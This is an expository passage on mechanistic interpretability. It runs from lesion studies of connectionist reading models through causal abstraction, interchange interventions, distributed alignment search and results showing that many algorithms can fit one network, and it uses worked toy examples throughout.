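Artificial networks let researchers test the traditional inference on systems whose structure they know. The best-known case began with *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991), which trained a network to read 40 words by way of their meanings. Each concrete word was paired with an abstract word that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Meanings were patterns over 98 features, of which concrete words had 18.2 on average and abstract words had 4.7.

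In Plaut and Shallice's network, a direct pathway led from spelling to meaning through a small layer of intermediate units. A loop of "clean-up" units then moved an imperfect meaning towards the nearest familiar one. Plaut and Shallice deleted connections at random, making 50 separate lesions for each location and severity. Damage to the direct pathway mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Deleting half or more of the connections to or from the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more, as in the patient CAV.

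Every word used both pathways, but abstract words depended more on the direct pathway because they had few features for the clean-up units to work with. Concrete words got more help from the loop, so they were impaired more when it failed. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) analysed a version of this network and described it as having "no separable components". He also found that lesions of equal size had varying effects, so drawing conclusions from a single patient is risky. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit, although damage to each pathway typically produced a particular one.

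Bullinaria thinks the dispute with Plaut is mostly about the word "module". Sternberg's criterion gives this view some support, since an engineer can change the direct connections and the clean-up connections separately. The double dissociation correctly indicated that the network had more than one part, but anyone who inferred from it that one part read concrete words and the other abstract words would have been wrong.

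Bullinaria's own work with Nick Chater, *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), defended the traditional inference, with qualifications. They trained a network with 16 hidden units (the units between input and output) to copy strings of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Deleting one connection produced errors on 50% of these exceptions and 0.4% of the regular strings. Deleting another produced errors on 41.5% of the regular strings and none of the exceptions.

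That is a clear double dissociation from two single connections. But the network was only twice the minimum size for its task, so a few units and connections had a very large influence without performing any identifiable function. In the two larger networks reported in 1995, the double dissociations became single ones, and exceptions always failed first. Bullinaria explains that a network learns regular items sooner and ends up with more room for error on them, so they survive more damage. He warns that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before these accidental double dissociations disappear.

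Later simulations weakened this defence. Bullinaria himself found an exception in a network with 100 hidden units, when irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones in training. Light damage then mostly destroyed the regular items, and heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. At suitable levels of damage, the network showed a full double dissociation, although it had no module for either class. This result took careful balancing, but real languages have a similar frequency imbalance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

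Malharin and colleagues removed the hidden units. They trained ten networks with direct connections from spelling to meaning and connections among the meaning units, then damaged ten copies of each to make 100 simulated patients. Damage to the spelling connections usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some patients showed the reverse. Damage among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. The first result is a double dissociation from one set of connections, but by a lenient standard that counts any patient who is worse on one kind of word than the other. Random damage is bound to produce some patients of each kind. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this criticism of dissociations in general, after finding them in a network with a single route, where they were the two tails of a bell curve.

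### Removing a part and changing a factor

Disabling attention heads in a language model and recording which behaviour fails is a version of the neuropsychologist's experiment. The two-neuron network from the discussion of shared parts shows how this experiment can go wrong. Its neurons are *a* = G + H and *b* = G + 2H, and its margin is 3*a* − 2*b*. Consider two tasks that both query the word "doctor". The first is to answer "forest" when the glossary entry is present, and the second is to answer "hospital" when the entry is absent.

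| Network | Margin with entry | Margin without entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8 ("forest") | −9 ("hospital") |
| *a* removed | −70 ("hospital") | −36 ("hospital") |
| *b* removed | 78 ("forest") | 27 ("forest") |

Removing *a* eliminates the instructed answer but not the habitual one, and removing *b* does the opposite. An analyst who scored only right and wrong answers would find a perfect double dissociation and might label *a* the instruction neuron and *b* the habit neuron. Both labels would be wrong, because each neuron carries support for both answers.

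Sternberg's approach reveals the mistake. The analyst also runs the prompts with "class" and calculates how much the entry and the word each contribute to the margin. In the intact network, the entry contributes 17 and the word "doctor" contributes −9. Without *a*, these become −34 and −36, and without *b* they become 51 and 27. Each removal changes both contributions, so neither is selective. The earlier edit to the output weights halves the word's contribution and leaves the entry's unchanged. Changing the weights from 3 and −2 to 2 and −1.5 instead halves the entry's contribution to 8.5 and leaves the word's at −9. Together, these two edits supply all four findings that Sternberg requires, and they identify the components that the removals did not.

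Removal is also a crude change. Sternberg recommends factors that make a part work better or worse, because deleting the part can turn the process into a different one, as when the fruit picker switches hands. In prompts, repeating the glossary entry once, twice or five times would probably be a better factor than deleting it, and using several levels would make it easier to tell a systematic interaction from noise.

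Failing to find a selective edit or prompt does not prove that there is only one process. Sternberg points out that experiments can demonstrate modularity but not its absence, because there may always be a suitable factor that nobody has tried.

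## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Unlike a psychologist, an experimenter with a neural network can directly overwrite an internal quantity, such as the support that a glossary entry gives to "forest". But no neuron is labelled as holding that quantity, so the experimenter needs a hypothesis about which activations hold it. Causal abstraction provides the standard for deciding whether the network responds as that hypothesis predicts.

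### Intervening and translating, in either order

Call the network *N* and the proposed high-level model *A*, for algorithm. Two translations connect them. The function τ turns a complete state of the network into values for the variables of *A*, and the function ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on *A*. Let Run(*N*, *i*) be the state that *N* reaches after intervention *i*. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

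τ(Run(*N*, *i*)) = Run(*A*, ω(*i*)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm.

Suppose a network stores each variable in the toy model of the doctor prompt in a separate neuron, at a tenth of the variable's value. The neuron for G then holds 1.7 when the glossary entry is present, and τ multiplies every neuron's value by ten. An experimenter runs the doctor prompt and sets that neuron to 0. If the margin neuron drops to −0.9, the translated margin is −9, which matches the toy model's margin when G is set to 0. If the margin neuron drops only to −0.5, the equation fails, and the toy model misdescribes the network even if it predicts every ordinary output.

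Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed exact transformation in 2017 as a test of whether two causal models describe one system consistently. In the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extend it to interventions that modify a variable's existing rule, such as changing only the last digit of the number a neuron would have held. They need this extension because a quantity may occupy only part of a neuron's value or be spread over several neurons. They require these interventions to obey two laws that hold for ordinary variables. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and when one variable is set twice, the second setting must override the first.

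### A separate set of neurons for each variable

Constructive abstraction is stricter. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it in 2019 for causal models in general. It requires each variable X of the algorithm to have its own set of network variables, Π(X), and no two of these sets may overlap. A function π(X) then converts the values in that set into a value of X. Together, the sets and functions make up the alignment map. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the exact-transformation equation holds when

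τ(state) = the collection of values that each π(X) gives when applied to Π(X) in that state,

with ω defined in the same way. To find the value of X, the analyst looks only at X's own neurons. To set X, the experimenter sets all of X's own neurons and no others.

Some neurons may not belong to any set. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment map of this kind amounts to three operations: ignoring some network variables, merging others into groups, and treating some of a group's values as equivalent. Their main worked example uses all three and is small enough to check by hand.

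### The hierarchical equality network

In the task, the correct answer is "yes" if two pairs of objects both contain matching objects or both contain different ones, and "no" otherwise. If letters stand for objects, the answer is "yes" for AABB and ABCD and "no" for AABC. Psychologists have used versions of the task to study abstract thought in animals. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and several other species have not.

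An obvious algorithm has three steps:

- B₁ records whether the first pair matches.
- B₂ records whether the second pair matches.
- C is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree and "no" otherwise.

The same paper gives a simplified network for this task, with thirteen variables. Each of its four inputs, x₁ to x₄, can be 0 or 1 here. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The first hidden layer computes

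h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it does not, one of them is 1. The neurons h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The next layer compares the two results and also keeps a copy of each:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄.

The output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄),

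where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

The two minus signs in the last rule are easy to lose in copying, and the network fails without them:

| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | y with weights of −0.99 | y with weights of +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Different | No | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Different | Same | No | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Different | Different | Yes | 0 | 1.98 |

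With positive weights, the network would output "yes" only when both pairs match, which is a different task. The larger network in the journal article has the same design, and Geiger and colleagues' formula for its output subtracts both terms. Geiger sets the two weights to −0.999999 in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, the notebook that accompanies the article. The weights cannot be exactly −1, because y would then be 0 on every input and the network would always output "yes".

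The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, h₃ and h₄ to B₂, and y to C. It ignores the four *k* neurons, merges the *h* neurons into two groups, and treats the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) within a group as equivalent, since both mean "different". The last step is harmless because the next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons.

In the map from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, B₁ is "same" whenever h₁ and h₂ are equal. This is right for every state that an input can produce, but an experimenter could force both neurons to 1. That state would count as a match under the map, although it affects the output like a double-sized difference. If the second pair matches, y is then 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs "no" where the algorithm outputs "yes". The map therefore has to leave (1, 1) undefined, and the experimenter has to avoid that state.

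### Swapping one pair

An interchange intervention, also called patching, avoids such states by using only values that the network produces itself. The experimenter copies the activations of the neurons under study from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the prediction.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result, and then adds the third. The stored sum should then be 4 for the base input 1, 3, 5 and 9 for the source input 4, 5, 6. If the experimenter replaces the supposed stored sum in the base run with the one from the source run, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14, rather than the base total of 9 or the source total of 15.

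In the equality network, let the base input be 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source input be 1, 0, 0, 0. The experimenter copies the values of h₁ and h₂, the neurons for the first pair, from the source run into the base run.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

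In the last row, k₁ and k₂ are both 0 and k₃ and k₄ are both 1, so the sum inside the final ReLU is −1.98 and y is 0. This matches the algorithm's output, because the swap changes B₁ to "different" and B₂ was already "different".

These inputs are informative because the network outputs "no" for both. If h₁ and h₂ had carried the source's finished answer, the swap would have produced another "no". In the one-variable version of the doctor network, copying S transferred the finished margin from one prompt to another. Here the swap transfers an intermediate result, which the network combines with the base's second pair.

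There are 16 possible inputs, so each pair has 256 combinations of base and source. Swapping both pairs at once, with a separate source for each, adds 4,096 more. Nobody needs to run them all, because any swap puts the network in a state that it also reaches on some ordinary input, made up of the first pair from one input and the second pair from another. The network answers all 16 inputs correctly, so no swap can fail. The version in the journal article uses three shapes instead of two digits, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 single swaps for each pair and 531,441 double swaps. Geiger tested a sample of 2,048 swaps of all three kinds on a network with more objects, and every output matched the algorithm's.

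### Scoring an imperfect match

Exact transformation either holds or fails, and a hypothesis about a trained network will rarely hold exactly. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate transformation, for which the analyst has to choose three things: a score for how similar two states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the scores. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one such choice. It gives a swap a score of 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not, and takes the average:

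IIA = average over *i* of [output of τ(Run(*N*, *i*)) = output of Run(*A*, ω(*i*))].

The square brackets equal 1 when the equality holds and 0 when it fails, so IIA is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and imperfect IIA.

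In 2019, Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern proposed a more demanding measure, the largest error over all interventions. This measure can reveal a rare but systematic failure that an average would hide, but a single odd case can make an otherwise useful description score badly. An engineer who plans to rely on the description for safety has good reason to look at both the average and the maximum.

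Intermediate values of IIA are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose an analyst overlooks h₂ and assigns only h₁ to B₁. This map is wrong because h₁ is 0 both when the first pair matches and when it is 0, 1. Yet swapping h₁ alone gives the algorithm's output in 176 of the 256 combinations, an IIA of 69%. Assigning B₁ to a neuron that has no effect on the output would score 50%, because in half the combinations the base and source agree on whether the first pair matches, so the algorithm also predicts no change. The faulty map's score is therefore closer to that baseline than to the 100% of a correct map.

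The doctor prompt is an extreme case of this problem. When the experimenter replaces H with its value for "class", the toy model predicts that the margin will rise from 8 to 17, and "forest" wins either way. If IIA measures only which answer wins, a swap that does nothing will count as a success. An experimenter should either compare margins or choose prompts on which the predicted answer changes.

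A perfect IIA for all variables shows only that the network's outputs match the algorithm's under the swaps the analyst included. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) overstates this result by taking it to mean that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. An analyst could add a variable to the algorithm that computes something elaborate but has no effect on the answer. If the map assigns that variable to an idle neuron, IIA stays at 100%, although the network never performs the extra computation.

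### Rotating activations before dividing them

In the handmade network, each variable has its own neurons. Training does not particularly favor this arrangement, and trained networks tend to spread several quantities over the same neurons, so swapping whole neurons moves a mixture of quantities. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow the analyst to rewrite the network in new coordinates before looking for a constructive abstraction, provided the rewriting is reversible, so that no information is lost.

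Rotation is the simplest useful case. Suppose two neurons store the glossary's support G and the habit's support H as

*a* = 0.8G + 0.6H and *b* = 0.8H − 0.6G,

and the output stage computes 0.2*a* − 1.4*b*, which equals G − H. The base is the doctor prompt, where G is 17 and H is 9. The source has no glossary entry and queries "class", so all its values are 0.

| What the experimenter copies from the source | *a* | *b* | Margin |
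|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | −3 | 8 |
| Neuron *a* | 0 | −3 | 4.2 |
| Neuron *b* | 19 | 0 | 3.8 |
| The combination 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, which equals H | 13.6 | −10.2 | 17 |
| The combination 0.8*a* − 0.6*b*, which equals G | 5.4 | 7.2 | −9 |

The toy model predicts a margin of 17 after a swap of H and −9 after a swap of G. Swapping either neuron alone gives neither result, but swapping one of the two combinations gives 17 and swapping the other gives −9. The combinations are the two neuron axes rotated by about 37 degrees. In these rotated coordinates, the network separates H and G as cleanly as the handmade network does.

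Here the right rotation follows from the formulas. In a trained network, the analyst has to find it, and a hidden layer may have thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training the rotation while leaving the network's weights fixed:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the vector of activations at a chosen layer in each run.
2. Rotate both vectors.
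3. In the base's rotated vector, replace the coordinates reserved for one high-level variable with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, in small steps that make the algorithm's predicted output more likely, and repeat with new inputs.

Because the search fits the rotation to its training swaps, a fair IIA has to come from swaps that it did not train on.

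The method came from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which found perfect alignments for equality relations in trained networks. Geiger describes a similar network, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. After training on about a million examples, it correctly answered at least 99% of test questions about objects it had not seen before. We cannot tell from its accuracy or by looking at its weights whether it compares the pairs separately. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, researchers in the original experiments could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of individual neurons, but they could align the variables with the network by rotating just one hidden layer.

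The 2023 paper also found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, the relation in which one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". But that representation broke down into parts that encoded the identities of the two words. Swaps that seemed to transfer the entailment relation may therefore have transferred the word identities, from which later layers computed the relation. The equality representations did not break down in this way, which is better evidence that the network had already computed equality by that point.

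DAS leaves several choices to the analyst. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that the analyst has to search by hand for the number of dimensions to reserve for each variable. Its version, Boundless DAS, learns this number along with the rotation. *HyperDAS* automates another part of the search by training a second network to choose which token positions to examine.

A failed search is weak evidence that the variable is missing, because the analyst may have tried the wrong layer, or a rotation may not be enough. The second problem occurs in the two-neuron network from the discussion of shared parts, where *a* = G + H and *b* = G + 2H. There G equals 2*a* − *b* and H equals *b* − *a*. These two directions are not perpendicular, so no rotation separates them exactly, though a slanted set of axes does. This raises the further question of how much freedom the analyst should have in choosing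 such maps.

### Setting each variable alone, and both at once

For someone who claims that a network contains two processes, constructive abstraction turns part of the claim into three requirements.

The two variables need separate realisers, meaning neurons or rotated coordinates that do not overlap. If G and H both occupied the whole of the same two neurons, setting H would overwrite G, and the result would depend on which one the experimenter set first. The variables can share neurons if they occupy different coordinates, as in the rotated network.

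Each variable must also have the predicted effect when the experimenter sets only that variable. For any prompt, replacing H should change the habit's contribution to the margin and leave the glossary's contribution unchanged. This test applies Sternberg's idea of selective influence to internal quantities.

The experimenter must then set both variables at once, from two different sources. Under the algorithm, the output should now depend only on the sources and not on the base prompt. Swapping one variable at a time cannot show this, because the other variable still comes from the base and can be consistent with any other information about the base that the network stores.

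A hypothetical network stores G in neuron *g* and H in neuron *h*, and also keeps a back-up copy of each value, computed directly from the prompt. Its output stage compares each neuron with its copy. If at most one neuron differs from its copy, the margin is *g* − *h*. If both differ, the network calculates the margin from the copies alone.

On the four prompts (with or without the glossary entry, and with "doctor" or "class"), this network passes all 16 swaps of *g* and all 16 swaps of *h*. The experimenter then takes the doctor prompt as the base and replaces both neurons with their values from the "class" prompt that has no entry. The algorithm predicts a margin of 0, but the network returns the original 8. Of the 64 possible double swaps, 16 fail, so IIA is 100% for each variable alone and 75% for the two together. Pooling all 96 swaps would give an IIA of 83% and obscure the fact that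 every failure is of the same kind, so an experimenter should report the double swaps separately.

The handmade equality network could not fail in this way, because all information about the inputs passes through its four *h* neurons. In a language model, a bypass is much harder to rule out. If the experimenter changes one vector at the end of the doctor prompt, the vectors at earlier positions still contain information about the glossary entry, and attention heads in later layers can read it. A failed double swap suggests that the proposed model has left out such a route. The two variables may still be real, but they do not fully explain the answer.

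Interchange interventions don't change the weights, so passing all three tests does not show that an engineer could change the processes independently by editing the weights. Even the single routine that served both glossary entries and trained associations could pass every swap if its two contributions were in separate neurons.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats abstraction, after a reversible change of coordinates, as necessary for a network to implement an algorithm, but does not claim that it is sufficient. One reason for caution is that a different way of dividing the same network may pass the same tests.

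## Several algorithms can fit the same network

A two-process model and a one-process model of the same network may both pass every interchange intervention, under different alignment maps. In that case, the test doesn't determine how many processes there are. This happens more often when the analyst has more freedom in choosing the map, and almost always when the choice is unrestricted.

### Two circuits and a translation

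*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* clearly illustrates the problem with two logic circuits. Both perform the hierarchical equality task on four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. For the other variables, 1 means "same" or "yes" and 0 means "different" or "no".

- The pairwise circuit is the familiar three-step algorithm, in which B₁ and B₂ each compare one pair and C compares B₁ with B₂.
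- The all-in-one circuit has a variable D₁, which is also 1 if A₁ equals A₂, and a variable D₂, which computes the complete answer from all four inputs. C copies D₂.

The circuits give the same output for all 16 inputs, but their outputs can differ when an experimenter sets B₁ or D₁ to 0, the value it takes when the two members of the first pair are not equal.

| First pair | Second pair | C in either circuit | C after setting B₁ to 0 | C after setting D₁ to 0 |
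|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output changes in the pairwise circuit whenever the first pair had matched, but it never changes in the all-in-one circuit, because no other variable there depends on D₁.

A one-to-one translation nevertheless turns the all-in-one circuit into the pairwise one. It sets B₁ to D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. This works because D₂ indicates whether the two equalities have the same truth value, so D₁ and D₂ together determine the second equality. The translation can be reversed because D₁ is B₁, and D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ equals B₂.

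What would an experimenter have to do to the all-in-one circuit to match setting B₁ to 0? The operation must make B₁ equal 0 and leave B₂ following its usual rule, "A₃ equals A₄". Since B₁ is D₁, D₁ must be 0. D₂ must be 1 exactly when B₂ equals B₁, which now means when B₂ is 0, and that happens when A₃ differs from A₄. The experimenter therefore sets D₁ to 0 and replaces D₂'s rule with "A₃ differs from A₄". Down the four rows of the table, the output is then 0, 1, 0, 1, just as in the pairwise circuit. (The paper prints a different operation here, with D₁ at 1 and the rule "A₃ equals A₄", but that one matches setting B₁ to 1.)

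The right edit also depends on earlier edits. If the experimenter has already set B₂ to 1, setting B₁ to 0 means fixing D₂ at 0, because B₂ no longer depends on A₃ and A₄. When edits take earlier ones into account in this way, they obey the same laws as ordinary interventions, and the pairwise algorithm is an abstraction of the all-in-one circuit after translation.

The paper acknowledges that many people would still deny that the all-in-one circuit runs the pairwise algorithm. The edit that supposedly sets B₁ affects the output only by rewriting D₂, and changing D₁ just keeps the translated values consistent. The paper also accepts the odd consequence that an operation someone could perform on the circuit, rather than any set of its states, represents "the first pair matches". Woodward's criterion counts more firmly against the pairwise reading. No variable in the all-in-one circuit follows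 the rule "A₃ equals A₄", so an engineer could change that comparison only by rewriting the rule that also compares the first pair.

The same is true of the one-variable network for the doctor prompt, since the code that splits S into two variables is a translation of this kind. But forbidding all translations would be too strict, because it would also exclude the rotated network, which passes the swaps of G and H once the analyst changes the axes.

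### Counting the explanations of small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports how many explanations fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In one search, researchers started with two algorithms, both formulas for XOR, and tried every possible way of assigning each formula's steps to groups of neurons. Excluding redundant variants, 159 assignments had an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

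The other search began with the network. The researchers removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each with logic gates such as AND or OR. A label was acceptable if some threshold on the neuron's activation separated the cases in which the gate gives 1 from those in which it gives 0. The sub-networks had 45,543 consistent labellings in total, an average of about 536 each.

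The paper calls two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same way but propose different algorithms or put the algorithm in different places. Most of these explanations are incompatible by that definition, but the definition is broad, and a second XOR network in the paper's appendix suggests that many of the disagreements are minor. That network has 59 working sub-networks with 114,230 labellings, and the appendix lists all 24 labellings of one sub-network.

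In half of those 24, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A neuron in the next layer then counts as the OR of these two in some labellings and as a copy of NAND in others, with the same threshold. The two labels disagree only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1. No input can produce that combination, but an experimenter could force it and see which label is right. Another neuron has three levels of activation, so a two-valued gate describes it poorly, and the labellings differ over whether the middle level counts as 0 or 1.

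The search that began with algorithms was more selective on this network. It tested 56 formulas for XOR using interchange interventions on whole neurons, and only four had a mapping with perfect IIA. The four are variations on one idea. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another, "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is", is logically the same and uses the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two add a redundant step.

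When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled sub-networks from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled sub-network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that reproduced their output.

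Whether it matters that several algorithms fit the same network depends on what someone wants from an explanation. The paper suggests that an engineer might be content with any explanation that predicts and controls the network. It also draws a comparison to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions from different starting points. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help much, since doing so did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

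Someone can claim that a network contains two processes without showing that only one explanation fits it. Two accounts that place the habit's contribution in different neurons both support the claim. The claim is in doubt only if an account with separate variables for glossary and habit fits no better than an account with one variable for the finished margin.

### Every algorithm that gives the right answers

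Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this trouble is general if the analyst may use any reversible map on each layer. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one. Text prompts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
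3. At every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for at least one setting of the activations.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. A suitable map gives 100% IIA whether the experimenter swaps one variable, swaps several, or swaps in values from runs that already included other swaps.

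Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though apparently it rarely does.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. A simplified version for the doctor prompt needs only three neurons in a layer, one for G, one for H and one spare. Each of the four prompts puts the layer into a different state. The map assigns each state a number and sets all three new coordinates to that number. The prompt with the glossary entry and "doctor" might become (1, 1, 1), and the prompt with "doctor" but no entry might become (3, 3, 3). Each coordinate now identifies the whole prompt, so an analyst can read G from the first coordinate and H from the second, but could also read any other fact about the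 prompt from either one.

The experimenter takes the prompt with no entry as the base and replaces its G with the value from the prompt that has one. The code becomes (1, 3, 3). No prompt produces this code, so the map may send it back to any state of the layer that is not already in use. According to the algorithm, G is now 17 and H is 9, so "forest" should win. The map therefore sends (1, 3, 3) to a state from which the later layers output "forest". The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists, and there is a continuous region of them because a small enough change in the activations does not alter a clear winner. Swaps can produce only countably many codes, so there are enough states for each code to have its own, and the map remains one-to-one.

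This construction does not require the network to combine G and H. Whoever builds the map works out what the algorithm would answer, then finds a state that makes the network give that answer. The same method would fit an algorithm with the single variable S, or one whose intermediate variable records whether the prompt has an odd number of letters, provided the final answers are right. Perfect IIA under an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network runs two processes rather than one.

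The theorem applies only when the algorithm and the network already give the same answers, so it concerns only how the network performs a given task. It guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. The usual summary, "any algorithm fits any network", leaves out both limits. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

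The theorem also covers only which answer scores highest, not by what margin. To reproduce the margin after every swap, the map would need a state for each margin that the algorithm predicts, which requires a stronger version of the third assumption. Comparing margins is therefore a harder test than the one the theorem shows to be trivial. But a large layer may well have states for all the margins, so comparing them does not solve the problem in principle.

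### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find powerful maps in practice. They compared a map that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map that essentially rotates the activations (as in distributed alignment search), and a reversible neural network (RevNet) that can bend and stretch the activation space in complicated ways.

Their first experiments repeated the original ones on distributed alignment search, with a three-layer network that had learned the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, but with the RevNet it was nearly perfect in all three. The conclusion that the equalities are present in the early layers and that the network has merged them by the third therefore depends on using linear maps.

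The researchers then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still achieved an IIA of over 80%, against a baseline of about 50%. During training, simpler maps gradually caught up.

One algorithm copies the first of the four objects into a variable and computes the rest of the answer in one step. Its IIA in the trained network stayed near 50% with every map tried, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs among 1,280,000 with the same activations, so the network had apparently kept the information. When they trained the RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, it reached an IIA of over 99% on those swaps, but with the full training set it could not exceed 55% even on the examples it had trained on. They conclude that the RevNet was too small to represent the required map.

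Measurements of distance between activations support this explanation. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs that shared both equality values were about 45 times closer together than the closest activations for inputs that did not. The network kept the identity of the first object only as tiny differences between activations, but kept the equalities as large ones. The failure is encouraging because it means that researchers can still use a map of limited power to reject an algorithm that must fit according to the theorem.

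The language-model experiments are more worrying. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. The experiments used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters.

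| Pythia models | Learned the task? | IIA before training, with a RevNet | IIA after training, with a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 and 70 million parameters | No | 100% | Lower than before training |
| 160 and 410 million parameters | Yes | 100% | Nearly perfect |

The algorithm fitted untrained models and two trained models that cannot do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network answers correctly. The drop in the small models after training may be because their activations had become so similar in direction that the RevNet could not easily extract the information it needed.

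A network that fails a task can still appear to match an algorithm that succeeds at it. Swaps that use the same input as base and source would expose the mismatch, because the network's ordinary answer is often wrong, but random sampling rarely produces such swaps. In nearly all the others, the map produces a state that the network would not have reached by itself, and the map can be trained so that these states lead to the right name. Reports of IIA should therefore include the network's ordinary accuracy.

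The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect from the start, so it did not show when learning began. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to take this as evidence that the model encodes the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify that conclusion formally. IIA with the linear map also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the linear map, too, may have learned part of the task.

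In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues used the same names in the training and test sentences, and the RevNet reached a high IIA with both the trained and untrained models. When they tested the maps on new names, the RevNet's alignment with the untrained model failed. In the trained model, the RevNet still aligned perfectly and the linear map did fairly well. This is good evidence that the map for the untrained model had learned how to handle particular names, while the map for the trained model had captured something more general.

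Researchers met a similar problem with probing, an older method in which they train a small predictor, or probe, to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and a weak one may miss it. Sutter and colleagues note that the field never agreed on how powerful a probe should be, and interchange interventions have not removed the need to decide.

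### Rocks, walls and networks

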